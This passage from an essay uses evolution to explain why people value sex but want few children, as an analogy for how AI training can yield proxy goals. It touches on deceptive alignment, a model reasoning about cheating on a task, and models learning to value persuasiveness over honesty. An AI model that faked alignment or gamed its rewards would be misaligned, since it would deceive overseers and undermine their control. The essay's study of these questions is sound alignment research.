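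Hunger and taste fit this explanation nearly as well. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a summary of current knowledge about nutrition would run to thousands of pages, and they think it would probably still be less useful than the guidance people get from their tastes. A child who refuses bitter leaves and asks for fruit is following some of that guidance without having studied nutrition.

Their model also shows why some urges are so hard to override. Suppose that p − q is on average a + b·δ, where a and b are positive numbers. The best taste is then y = a/b, which is 0.2 when a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. If the agent's estimates are less informative, so that b is only 0.1, the best taste rises to 1, which outweighs any estimate short of complete certainty that accepting leads to failure. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this with blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds and are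 unlikely to have reliable information against.

Samuelson and Swinkels use a similar argument to explain why people who know that a snake is harmless often stay afraid of it, while few people fear mushrooms. They imagine a snake-infested swamp where one crossing in 1,000 ends in a bite, which is always fatal, and a poisonous mushroom that kills two out of every 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but nearly everyone who eats it survives and learns not to do it again. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe usually gets no warning before the fatal bite. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when people believe they are safe.

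### Sex

Sex is a harder case for this explanation, because adults know that it can lead to children. As a reader of Harth's guide objected, anyone who wanted descendants could work out that having sex would help. The plan takes little computation, since with a 2% chance of a birth from each encounter, the average wait is 50 encounters, or about half a year for a couple who have sex twice a week. People would also only have to work this out once, or hear it from someone else, whereas the child in Hubinger and colleagues' example would have to work out what to do about each new danger.

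Samuelson and Swinkels' model offers a partial answer. People can know that sex can produce a child without knowing whether a particular encounter is worth the risk, which depends on the partner, the chance of conception and the child's prospects, among other things. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from the pleasure people take in sex that people are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits. They suggest that this may also be why people get carried away in the heat of the moment. When someone is still deciding whether to court a partner, their judgement about the other person is fairly useful, so it makes sense for it to influence the decision. Once the opportunity is there, only the value of sex is left to judge, and people judge that badly, so a strong desire may do better than deliberation.

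This could explain why people enjoy sex even if they also want children, but not why they want so few. In the model, the agent always values success itself, and Samuelson and Swinkels show that an agent that did not would do worse. Suppose success means another surviving child, and the agent can choose between sex with and without contraception. Both are equally pleasant, but only the second offers a good chance of success. The agent would use contraception only when a birth now would reduce its total number of surviving descendants, for example because it came too soon after the last one. But most people in the UNFPA survey who named an ideal number of children wanted only a few, and many people use contraception to avoid having more than they want.

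A defender of the explanation can reply with Yudkowsky's point that the desire for sex evolved before any animal understood that mating leads to offspring. Animals without that understanding could not mate in order to have offspring, so they needed a direct motive to mate, and people inherited that motive.

Hubinger and colleagues give a more general reason to expect this order. A system has to predict how its actions affect a proxy in order to pursue it. Pursuing the training reward itself also requires predicting how the proxy affects the reward, and this second ability is of little use without the first. A process that improves a system in small steps will therefore tend to make it good at pursuing proxies first, and only later, if ever, make it pursue the reward.

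The reply is convincing about animals, but the example of children supports it less well for sex than for pain. Toddlers have to avoid injury before they can understand why, whereas sexual desire usually becomes strong at puberty, when people are old enough to understand how babies are made. The case for an innate desire for sex therefore rests mainly on ancestors who never learned this.

This explanation can also account for why the desire did not fade once people had the knowledge. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, the best taste for an act shrinks to zero only if the agent judges close cases correctly, and people probably still judge the value of a particular encounter badly. Someone who wrongly decides that reproduction can wait may also get no warning until it is too late, like the person who is wrong about the swamp. A desire that persists despite good reasons against it would protect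 against that mistake.

So the difficulty of calculating fitness explains well why people want sex for its own sake, but not why they lack an equally dependable desire for many children, since they could act on that desire without calculating fitness. Whether natural selection could have built such a desire into their brains is a separate question.

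## Second explanation: genes cannot easily refer to the idea of a child

To give people a reliable desire for many children, natural selection would have needed genes that connect reward to the idea of a child. This could have failed because people lacked the right idea, because the idea took too much DNA to encode, or because each brain forms it through experience, in a place that genes cannot specify in advance. Discussions of the human case often treat these as a single obstacle, but solving one can leave the others unsolved.

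### Concepts people lacked

Early humans could not have wanted inclusive genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it and no way to form one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nothing early humans could see or hear would have let them infer that DNA exists or how their actions affected their fitness.

The idea of a son or daughter, by contrast, was available to nearly everyone. Knowing that sex causes births matters later, because someone who wants a child needs that knowledge to plan for one, and a man needs it to work out which children are his.

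Nobody knows when people first understood this, because the knowledge leaves no fossils. It seems to be very widespread among recent societies, though people have explained conception in different ways. Many communities in parts of lowland South America have held that men who sleep with a woman during her pregnancy help to form the child, so a child can have several biological fathers. Early anthropologists reported that Trobriand Islanders, in the Pacific, denied that fathers play any physical part in conception, but later anthropologists disputed how literally the islanders meant it.

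Such beliefs would have made a desire for children a less accurate guide to fitness, since a man might count children who carry none of his genes as his own. Still, the South American beliefs connect sex with children, so anyone who held them and wanted children had a reason to have sex. A woman also knows which children she has borne, whatever she believes about conception. So mistaken ideas about conception do not explain why people want two children rather than eight.

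### The information funnel

An innate desire also has to fit into DNA. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters directly, but natural selection changes DNA, which affects the brain only indirectly, through growth and learning. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel.

The human genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually. It has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, which makes about 6 billion bits in all. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, and storing just one bit for each would take more than 16,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Genes can therefore supply only compact rules for growth and learning, and experience has to supply most of the detail.

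Hubinger and colleagues infer that some desires can be specified much more briefly than others. An innate model of food or pain can be very short because it relates directly to sensory input. A desire for fitness would have needed a long description because early humans could not have learned any of the details from experience. Their DNA would have had to contain a model of DNA itself and of the various things that affect fitness.

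This obstacle is much smaller for children, because people do learn the idea of a child from experience. *Inner Alignment* describes two ways training could make a system pursue something it already understands. Training could rebuild the whole concept inside the system's objective, or it could add a pointer, a short reference to the concept the system has already learned. Harth expects training to add a pointer because, he says, a single number is typically enough for one. His human example is love for parents. Writing a detailed model of "parents" into DNA seems harder than making a child love whoever it has learned to recognize as its parents. He warns that the analogy with evolution may not work here, but if it does, a desire for children would need only a short reference to "my kids".

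Harth also describes a drawback of pointers. If a pointer picks out slightly the wrong thing, a better understanding of the world will not correct the error, because the system wants whatever the pointer picks out.

### No fixed address in the brain

To refer to an idea, genes would have to specify where in the brain it is represented. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that they cannot do this for most of the ideas people care about.

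He begins with designers who want an AI to value trees. They expect it to learn a concept of trees much like their own, and they want to give it a goal that depends on how many trees it believes there are. But before training starts, they do not know which parts of the network will hold the concept or in what form, so they cannot write a rule that finds the concept and reads off the number of trees.

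Turner thinks the human genome faces the same difficulty. A child learns about death, family and status from experience, and the neurons that represent these ideas probably do not form in a predictable place. Genes help build the whole brain, including its ideas, just as designers choose the training method and the data. But genes cannot specify a circuit that becomes active only when a person thinks about death, so they cannot directly attach fear to that thought. They also cannot directly reward thoughts about one's family. By the same reasoning, they could not directly reward a plan to have a third child.

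The senses are an exception. Nerve cells in the retina grow in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a simple detector for cute faces and connect that detector to reward.

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, from Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of connecting symbols to what they stand for. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies she thinks Byrnes is stupid. A pattern of activity in his cortex represents this, and it has to trigger his innate wish to be liked and admired. His genes cannot have wired up that pattern, because he learned about Rita, politics and grammar during his life. Saying that his brain learns the connection is not enough either, because learning needs a signal that shows when the connection is right, and the source of that signal still has to be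 explained.

Genes might be able to locate a concept by its position in the brain if concepts form in roughly the same arrangement in everybody. Detectors for edges develop first, in a known part of the visual cortex, then detectors for shapes, and the concept of a person might develop at a reliable distance from those. Turner replies that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit that depended on the concept of a person being in the usual place would not work in them, yet they care about others. He concludes that no such circuit was an important cause of people's concern for each other.

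Turner initially gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people. After talking to Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8%. He later lowered this to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about newly hatched chicks. Konrad Lorenz had considered their pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. If even pecking depends on earlier movements, an innate detector for an abstract idea looks less likely. These percentages are personal estimates, and the blind-person argument rules out only one design.

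A reader of Turner's essay added evidence that experience affects even basic perception. Researchers in the 1960s tested 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two lines make one look longer than the other. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer. San foragers of the Kalahari did not see the illusion. The researchers suspected that growing up among the square corners of buildings produces the illusion. This evidence makes it less plausible that concepts have fixed locations in the brain, but it does not rule out other ways for genes to refer to them.

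### Does selection need an address?

*The heritability of human values*, which criticizes the theory of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope, objects that natural selection never has to examine a finished brain. Genetic variants build slightly different bodies and brains, and the variants that work better spread. Nobody thinks the genome has to locate a spine or a retina to produce one, but the essay says that if Turner's argument were sound, evolution could not have built those either.

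This misreads the argument, which is about how a brain develops, not how selection works. The genetic recipe for a spine doesn't depend on what its owner will learn, and neither does the recipe for the blink reflex, which babies are born with. But a fear of death in the abstract requires an idea that the child does not yet have, so the recipe must somehow connect fear to that idea once it has formed.

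The essay is right, however, that a desire can vary with genes even if no gene refers to what the person desires. Mathematical ability is partly heritable, although DNA presumably contains no mathematics. Genes can influence how fast people learn, what holds their attention or how pleasant they find a baby's smell, and any of these might change how many children they want. Selection could then strengthen the desire for children even if no gene refers to a child. Turner himself expects the genome to have indirect ways of influencing what people come to value, and he hopes that AI designers can use similar ones.

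Another reply is that genes could locate a learned concept, such as "tree", by encoding the equivalent of a few rough pictures of trees. A growing brain could then connect reward to whichever neurons respond most strongly to those pictures. Rough pictures could be enough because they would only have to distinguish the tree concept from the other concepts in the brain. The same method might work for more abstract ideas. Genes might identify death, for instance, as what follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an enemy unable to hurt anyone. But illness and enmity are themselves learned ideas that genes would have to find, so this method looks much more promising for things that people can see, hear or touch.

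### How an innate cue can train a learned one

Baby geese show how this can work. Genes can't encode what one particular goose looks like, so a gosling has to learn to recognize its mother. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, it becomes attached to a conspicuous object nearby and follows it from then on. The object is almost always its mother, but goslings raised apart from their mothers have become attached to boots and boxes.

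Byrnes proposes a mechanism that relies on dividing the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and rewards and has its own senses. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, as a separate and mostly innate visual system that serves this second part.

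In Byrnes's sketch, the gosling has an innate image processor that reacts to anything roughly like a mother. It also has a predictor, a small learning circuit whose output is hardwired to the innate part of the brain. During the critical hours, each time the image processor reacts, it sends the predictor a training signal, and the predictor learns to respond strongly to whatever the gosling is seeing at that moment, in all its detail. When those hours end, the training signal stops for good. The predictor now recognises one particular goose, and innate circuits can reward the gosling for being near it.

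In this design, genes build the circuit's output in a known place and experience determines its input, so the genes never have to locate the concept of the mother. Byrnes calls the sketch plausible but says he has not read enough of the research on imprinting to know whether it is correct.

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* also applies the idea to young children who are afraid of strangers. Innate circuits detect that an adult is present, from sight, sound and smell, and by default they produce fear. If the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the child relaxes, and its predictors learn to expect comfort from this person. At the next meeting, that expectation overrides the default. With a crude detector for adults and a capacity to learn, genes can thus produce a different reaction to familiar people without listing who they are. (This is another illustration of what an innate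 circuit could do, and Byrnes does not claim that children definitely work this way.)

Fear of spiders depends on the same combination. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a later post by Byrnes, suggests that the brainstem responds to simple patterns of shape and movement. It sometimes reacts to a centipede or a harmless spider, and it misses a venomous spider that looks odd and keeps still. But people also get nervous when someone tells them a spider is behind them, and no innate visual detector could react to that. Byrnes proposes that a predictor learns which thoughts accompany the brainstem's alarm and can then set off the alarm by itself when those thoughts return.

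The predictor could learn the wrong connection. If someone is daydreaming about the singer Taylor Swift when a spider appears, the predictor might connect the alarm with her. Byrnes thinks this is prevented because the person's attention shifts involuntarily to the spider before the predictor learns. He says he is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the role of attention. A reader of Turner's essay mentions a somewhat different account, in which people are more likely to learn to fear spiders and snakes because they pay more attention to such shapes, and evolution did not bias the fear system itself. On either account, genes influence the fear through the animal's appearance and do not need a concept of venom.

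### Sex, babies and the number of children

Genes can easily reward sex in this way because it involves touch, and the nerves that carry touch grow in predictable places. A commenter on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* adds that simple organisms sought food and reproduced long before complex brains existed, so genes already had systems for regulating the body. When brains began to learn complicated models of the world, genes could connect them to those older systems through internal sensations such as hunger. Sexual desire could therefore build on systems that offered no similar basis for a plan to have descendants.

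Attraction also needs some learning. Another commenter on Turner's essay describes a general method called "proxy matching", in which an innate circuit roughly picks out a target while the brain is still learning, and a more accurate learned circuit gradually takes over. For sexual attraction, the innate circuits might start with the general human form and add signs such as symmetry and body shape. Other circuits could reduce attraction to the people who were most familiar in childhood, usually siblings.

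The errors people make fit this account. Sexual images can arouse people even though a picture cannot conceive a child, and the sexual inhibition between siblings can fail when they grow up apart. A condom leaves in place most of the cues that lead to sexual pleasure. If the reward depends on those cues and not on the prospect of a child, we have no reason to expect contraception to remove it.

Turner replies that such examples all depend on things the senses detect directly, so they do not show that genes can find an abstract concept in the brain. The commenter answers that proxy matching does reach learned concepts, but only reliably when a creature grows up in fairly normal conditions. They disagree mainly about what counts as reaching a concept. The gap between what evolution selected for and what humans want depends on which desires proxy matching can produce, and it clearly can produce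 attachment to a child.

A newborn provides many cues: a round face, a cry, a smell and constant closeness. A comment under *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* suggests that these could train a predictor for "my kid", much as a goose trains the predictor in her gosling. This predictor would have to keep learning, because parents still love a child who no longer looks like a baby. It would also make mistakes, because puppies and baby rabbits share some of the cues. People become fond of these animals even though they know the animals are not relatives. Adoptive parents can also love a child as their own while knowing that the child is not genetically theirs, as we would expect from Harth's point about pointers.

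The cue-based account also fits Brase and Brase's finding that the desire for a baby depends on pleasant and unpleasant experiences with babies. It can explain why a man who would do anything for the daughter he has brought up takes no interest in donating sperm. His daughter's face, voice and smell have given him cues for years, but he would get none from the children he might have through a sperm bank, or from the idea of having as many descendants as possible.

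These limits can explain why people's love of children is a poor match for fitness, but not the strength of that love or why people want so few children. Genes that can make one baby delightful could presumably make a third or an eighth just as delightful, or make parents restless whenever there was no infant in the house. This would not require an abstract concept of descendants, only stronger rewards for cues that people already respond to.

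### Grandchildren

Grandchildren make a good test of the missing-concept explanation. The number of surviving grandchildren is a much better measure of fitness than how much sex someone has, and people understood what grandchildren were long before they knew about genes. If the missing concept were the only obstacle, selection should have given people a strong desire for grandchildren and weakened the motives that compete with it.

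This does not seem to have happened. One critic of the missing-concept explanation reports that picturing a couple of grandchildren feels nicer than picturing none, but that a hundred would be worse, partly because he values calm and comfort. His wish to read books guides his days far more than any thought of descendants. He believes his fitness would be higher if his only motive were to have as many grandchildren as possible. This is one person's introspection, but he does not seem unusual, judging by the UNFPA figures on ideal family size.

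Someone who blames the missing concept can reply that a concept is only the beginning. For selection to favour a desire for grandchildren, several things must hold at once:

- People must sometimes want grandchildren and make plans with that aim.
- They must carry out those plans.
- The plans must work better than what people would otherwise have done. (Someone who spends the day calculating might get eaten.)
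- Genetic differences must make the desire stronger in some people than in others, so that selection has something to act on.

Nobody could meet the first condition for inclusive genetic fitness, so the other conditions did not matter. For grandchildren, the first condition can at least be met, so the failure must come at a later one. Perhaps early humans could not plan that far ahead, or perhaps the planning used more resources than its benefits justified, as the explanation based on computation would suggest. Selection also tends to modify existing mechanisms, so it may have been easier to adjust the pleasure people take in babies than to add a new goal. There may also have been no small genetic change that strengthened the desire for grandchildren without disturbing other desires.

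The reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the missing concept explains the gap. People have long had a usable stand-in for fitness and still do not pursue it very hard. Nobody has shown which of the remaining conditions failed. The condition about genes probably did not, because any heritable trait that makes people fonder of small children could also make them hope for grandchildren.

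### Language models already have the concepts

In a December 2025 talk on how human-like AI motives need to be, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AIs made with current methods will end up with a tangle of strange, alien drives, and natural selection is an important comparison in its argument. Carlsmith says the two cases differ notably in which concepts are available to become motives. The creatures that selection acted on did not necessarily have any concept of genetic fitness, whereas a language model has read an enormous amount of human writing before developers start to shape its behaviour with rewards. The model plausibly already has representations of human ideas, including goodness and badness, that training can use.

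He cites some evidence that models do use them. The personas that models adopt seem able to follow such notions. Researchers also find interpretable features inside the networks, although they may be selecting the clearest examples. Producing assistants that behave reasonably has also not been very hard so far.

This removes a good deal from the analogy with sex and reproduction. A model that knows what honesty is does not have the early human's problem of wanting something it has never conceived of. The information funnel does not apply either, since gradient descent adjusts the network's own parameters and has no need to squeeze a concept through anything like DNA. Turner's designers had to specify the value of trees before the AI had learned about trees. In a language model, the concept is already in the network when the rewards begin, and training can strengthen its influence on behaviour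 even if nobody knows where it is. (If future systems do much more of their learning after training, the parameters will determine their later thoughts less directly, and some of the difficulty could return.)

But having a concept does not mean valuing it. People today can read about inclusive fitness, yet hardly anyone has adopted it as a goal. A defender of current AI training could object that people learn about fitness only after they have acquired other desires, whereas language models learn about honesty before anyone rewards them for it. That order probably helps, but it does not determine which of a model's many concepts the rewards will strengthen.

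Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives, because their cognition is very different from people's and they sometimes behave very oddly. He showed his audience a transcript in which a model considered whether to cheat on a task, and its reasoning kept breaking into repeated phrases about "illusions" and "marinade". He thinks it is unclear what to make of this, and that anyone who becomes more worried because of such transcripts should become less worried when a model behaves well.

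Harth's pointers show why the concepts available to a model can lead to a bad outcome as easily as a good one. If a model understands what its training rewards, it could come to pursue that sincerely, but deceptive alignment requires the same understanding. Even without deception, several concepts may fit the rewards equally well. For example, if human raters reward answers that are both honest and convincing, a model that knows the difference between honesty and persuasiveness could learn to value either.

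## Third explanation: the child comes too long after the act

Sex is pleasant immediately, while a child arrives about nine months later. Harth suggested that this delay would have made a desire for children work badly, because people discount the future. But researchers use "discounting" to mean several different things, and a nine-month delay matters much more for some of them than for others.

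In a decision, discounting means giving a benefit less weight because it comes later, as when someone takes £50 today instead of £60 next year. In learning, it limits how far back a reward can strengthen the actions that led to it, so a dog that gets a biscuit an hour after sitting down does not learn to sit. In natural selection, it means that an early birth can count for more than a late one.

### How people weigh a distant benefit

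The simplest rule for decisions is exponential discounting:

value now = A · γ^T

Here A is the size of the benefit, T is the number of steps until it arrives, and γ is the discount factor. People's choices usually fit a different rule better, called hyperbolic discounting:

value now = A / (1 + k·D)

D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. The value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If k is 0.01 per day, a benefit 270 days away keeps 27% of its value, and one 540 days away keeps 16%. Under exponential discounting, a benefit that kept 27% of its value at 270 days would keep only 7% at 540.

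Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds as a benefit gets closer. Someone whose k is 0.1 per day values £100 in 15 days at £40 now, so they prefer £50 today. Thirty days earlier, they would have preferred to wait, because the £50 would have been worth £12.50 and the £100 about £18. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, calls hyperbolic discounting a robust finding for both bodily appetites and deliberate matters such as planning for retirement.

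This could explain why someone who intends to use a condom sometimes does not. But that mistake produces more births, so it does not help explain why people have fewer children than they could.

If discounting makes the pleasures of a child seem smaller, it does the same to the burdens. The broken nights come after the birth, and the school shoes and university fees come years later. An impatient person might therefore want more or fewer children than a patient one, depending on when the pleasures and burdens arrive.

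### The discount rate that selection would favour

Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, tried to work out how patient natural selection should have made people. He considers a mother who can give up a small benefit now so that her daughter gets one a generation later, when the daughter is the age her mother is now. At that age, both have the same reproductive prospects. But their relatedness, r, is only 1/2, so by Hamilton's rule a gene for making the sacrifice spreads only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. A benefit one generation away therefore counts for half. If i is the yearly discount rate, T the length of a generation and ρ the growth rate of the population, then

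i = ln(2)/T + ρ

Rogers uses a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and assumes that prehistoric populations hardly grew. The rate is then 0.693/28.9, or about 2.4% a year.

The factor of two comes from kinship, not the delay. If the mother got the later benefit herself, r would be 1, and with a stable population this part of the formula would give no discount. She might still prefer to have the benefit early, because her remaining reproductive prospects decline with age. In a fuller calculation, where the benefit goes to whichever relative can use it best, Rogers finds that a 20-year-old woman should discount the next five years at 5.9% a year and the years between 35 and 40 at less than 1% a year.

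Selection depends on a gene's share of the population. When the population is growing, a child born now makes up a larger share of it than a child born in ten years. The biologist R. A. Fisher compared this to compound interest, treating a birth as the loan of a life, in a passage quoted in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* (Collins, 2013). At a growth rate of 1% a year, a birth ten years from now counts for about 90% of a birth today. For most of prehistory, the growth rate was so close to zero that this discounting would have been tiny.

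Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accept Rogers's general approach but argue that his prediction of 2% does not follow from it. His measure of reproductive prospects assumes that all children are alike, which cannot be true if some inherit more than others. They also point out that no single rate suits every mother. By Rogers's reasoning, a mother of 20 saving for when her newborn daughter is 20 requires a rate of about 3.5%, while a mother of 30 saving for when her newborn daughter is 30 requires about 2.3%. They add that he leaves out the risk that the daughter dies before she can benefit.

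For the question of sex and children, the exact rate hardly matters, as a comparison of several rates shows:

| Discount | What is left of a benefit |
|---|---|
| 2% a year, close to Rogers's long-term rate | 98.5% after nine months |
| 5.9% a year, Rogers's rate for a woman of 20 | 96% after nine months |
| 20% a year | 86% after nine months |
| γ = 0.99 a day | 7% after 270 days |
| γ = 0.9 a second | 0.2% after one minute |

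At any of the yearly rates, a couple who wanted a child would still want one that was nine months away. The daily rate would make nine months a serious obstacle, but few people plan with a rate that steep. Someone who discounted every benefit by 1% a day would value £100 in a year's time at about £2.50. The rate per second is absurd for a considered decision, but reasonable for how some brain cells respond to expected rewards. If the delay before a child arrives prevented people from evolving a strong desire for children, it probably did so through its effect on learning.

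### Seconds in the brain

When an animal's action turns out well, its brain has to strengthen the connections that produced the action. But the reward comes later, when other neurons are active. The problem of working out which earlier action led to a reward is called credit assignment. One solution is for each recently used connection to keep a temporary chemical trace. If dopamine, a signal associated with reward, arrives before the trace fades, the connection grows stronger.

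In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014) measured how long this trace lasts in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. The review *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* describes the procedure. The researchers released a signalling chemical onto a connection and made the receiving neuron fire just afterwards, ten times in about a second. They then triggered a burst of dopamine lasting about 0.3 seconds. After 15 rounds, they measured the spine, a small bump on the receiving neuron whose size indicates the strength of the connection.

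Yagishita and colleagues found that dopamine enlarged the spine only if it arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input. Dopamine had no effect if it came two seconds too early or four seconds after the activity had ended. Nine months is nearly 12 million times as long as the two-second limit.

A much longer trace would also strengthen acts that did not lead to the reward. The review gives the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle and succeeds on the third attempt, with each attempt taking about a second. If the trace fades in a tenth of a second, the reward comes too late to strengthen anything. If it lasts much longer than a second, the reward strengthens the two failed attempts nearly as much as the successful one. A trace suited to learning simple movements would therefore last about 0.2 to 2 seconds, which is close to what Yagishita and colleagues found.

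Other parts of the brain have longer windows. According to the review, a chemical that imitates noradrenaline can strengthen connections in the cortex even when it arrives five seconds late. In the hippocampus, which is important for memory, dopamine still works after a minute but not after half an hour. A separate process that makes new memories last can use signals that arrive up to about an hour later. All of these windows are far shorter than nine months.

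### Learning across longer delays

A brain does not have to connect an action directly to a distant reward. It can learn that one event predicts another and pass the value back along the chain. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, does this with the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of a situation s, r is the reward that follows, s′ is the next situation and α is the learning rate. The estimate for s moves towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′. The amount in square brackets is the prediction error, which many researchers think dopamine neurons signal.

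Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, measured how steeply these neurons discount. They trained eight mice to recognise four smells, which signalled that a drop of water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 and 9.375 seconds respectively. They then recorded how strongly 50 dopamine neurons responded to each smell. Some responded strongly only to the smell with the shortest delay, while the response of others declined gradually as the delay grew.

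In the 2023 preprint of the paper, Masset and colleagues report an average discount factor of 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron with the average factor would keep about 71% of its response at the shortest delay and less than half a percent at the longest, where a neuron with a factor of 0.9 would still keep 37%. The researchers also recorded 43 of the neurons while the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. Neurons that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that steepness is partly a property of the individual cell.

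This variety may explain why animals as a whole discount hyperbolically even though the individual neurons fit the exponential rule better. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) showed in a model that many exponential discounters acting together produce hyperbolic behaviour. For example, two discounters with factors of 0.3 and 0.9 per second average 0.6 after one second and about 0.17 after ten, because the one with the factor of 0.9 still contributes. A single discounter with a factor of 0.6 would fall to 0.006 after ten seconds.

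The mouse experiments used delays of less than ten seconds, so they do not show the longest delay a brain can handle. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that different parts of the rat striatum look ahead over different periods. This could help with behaviour ranging from singing a song to hunting for food, but even hunting takes hours rather than months.

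Passing value back along a chain would also take too many repetitions. In its simplest form, temporal-difference learning carries a reward back by one step each time the whole sequence occurs. If each step were a day, a mother would need about 270 births before any of the reward reached the act that started the pregnancy. With steps of ten days, she would need 27. A more efficient method would need fewer births, but most women have no more than a handful.

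A brain without any knowledge of conception would also have trouble telling which act led to the child. A couple who have sex twice a week will have done so nearly 80 times in the nine months before a birth, mostly after the conception. A trace that lasted nine months would therefore strengthen the wrong encounters too, along with unrelated behavior such as eating and arguing.

### Taste aversion

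Natural selection has extended the learning window for at least one kind of event, illness after eating or drinking. In the 1960s, the psychologist John Garcia and others let rats drink flavoured water and then made them ill with radiation or a drug. The rats later avoided the flavour, even if they had become ill hours after drinking. People also develop such aversions. Someone who ate prawns for dinner and was sick in the night may find prawns disgusting for years, even if the cause was a virus.

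The long window applies mainly to tastes and sickness. Rats that became ill after drinking water accompanied by lights and clicks learned little about the lights and clicks. Rats that received an electric shock instead did learn to avoid the lights and clicks, but learned little about the water's taste. Poison takes time to act, and this restriction makes the delay manageable because a sick animal has done thousands of things in the past six hours but has probably eaten only a few foods.

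So a brain built to look for a particular cause can learn despite a delay of hours. Natural selection might also have produced a brain that connected birth to sex. But the delay between sex and birth is roughly a thousand times longer than the delay between a meal and sickness, and many couples have sex much more often than they eat a bad meal. Such a brain would also have learned the connection only after the first child, when the person had already reproduced without knowing the connection. A reward at the time of sex avoids these difficulties.

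### Rewards for getting closer

Programmers face a similar problem when a reward comes at the end of a long task. A robot that gets no reward until it reaches its destination may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Programmers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping. These rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away, and it learned to ride in circles.

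In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of extra reward avoids this. The programmer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the situation is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it gets the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the programmer chooses. An agent earns a bonus for entering a promising situation and has to pay it back when it leaves. Over a whole task, the terms in the middle cancel:

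Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

The result depends only on where the agent started, assuming that the potential is zero at the end of the task or that the task lasts long enough for discounting to make the last term negligible. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. For the bicycle, let γ be 0.9 and let the potential be 1 near the goal and 0 far from it. Riding closer earns 0.9. Riding away again on the next step earns −1, which discounting turns into −0.9, so the full circle earns nothing.

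Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other form of extra reward can change the best policy in some environments. So if a programmer does not know the environment in advance, this form is the only safe choice.

Pleasure in sex resembles a shaping reward, because it comes early and encourages behaviour that can lead to a child. Unlike a learned expectation, however, it brings no later penalty if no child follows. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that the responses of one group of dopamine neurons closely match γV(t) − V(t−1), where V is the predicted value. This has the same form as F. If an animal has learned that a bell predicts food and the food stops coming, the prediction errors are negative, and in time the bell loses its appeal. If people enjoyed sex only because they had learned to expect a child from it, contraception would gradually make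 it less enjoyable, but an innate pleasure does not fade in this way.

### A toy case

An invented example shows how much this difference can matter. Let γ be 1, so delay has no effect on the totals. A creature gets 0.6 for each sexual encounter. A child is worth 1 to it, but rearing the child subtracts 0.8, which leaves 0.2. One pregnancy takes as much time as ten protected encounters. In that time, the creature can have either ten protected encounters or one unprotected encounter followed by a child.

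| | Ten protected encounters | One encounter and a child |
|---|---|---|
| The creature keeps the bonus | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 0.6 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.8 |
| It loses the bonus when each encounter ends | 10 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0 | 0.6 − 0.6 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

If the creature loses the bonus after each encounter, the bonus is a safe kind of shaping reward, with a potential of 0.6 during sex and 0 at all other times. The creature then chooses the child, as it would with no bonus. If it keeps the bonus, it chooses protection by a wide margin, although it values the child as much as before. It would then choose the child only if the child were worth more than 5.4 after subtracting the burden of rearing.

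These numbers are arbitrary, and real couples can have sex during pregnancy. But the result does not depend on the figure of ten, since even two protected encounters would earn 1.2. (The agents in Keys and Chests collected useless keys without getting any bonus for them.)

The learning window may explain why natural selection let people keep the bonus. The theorem guarantees that a safe shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but "best" means best according to the agent's own discounted rewards. For an animal that discounts by 10% a second, a birth in nine months is worth almost nothing, so its best policy already ignores births. If the animal lost the bonus after each encounter, it would have no reason to mate. The bonus can get such an animal to reproduce only by changing its policy, so the animal has to keep it.

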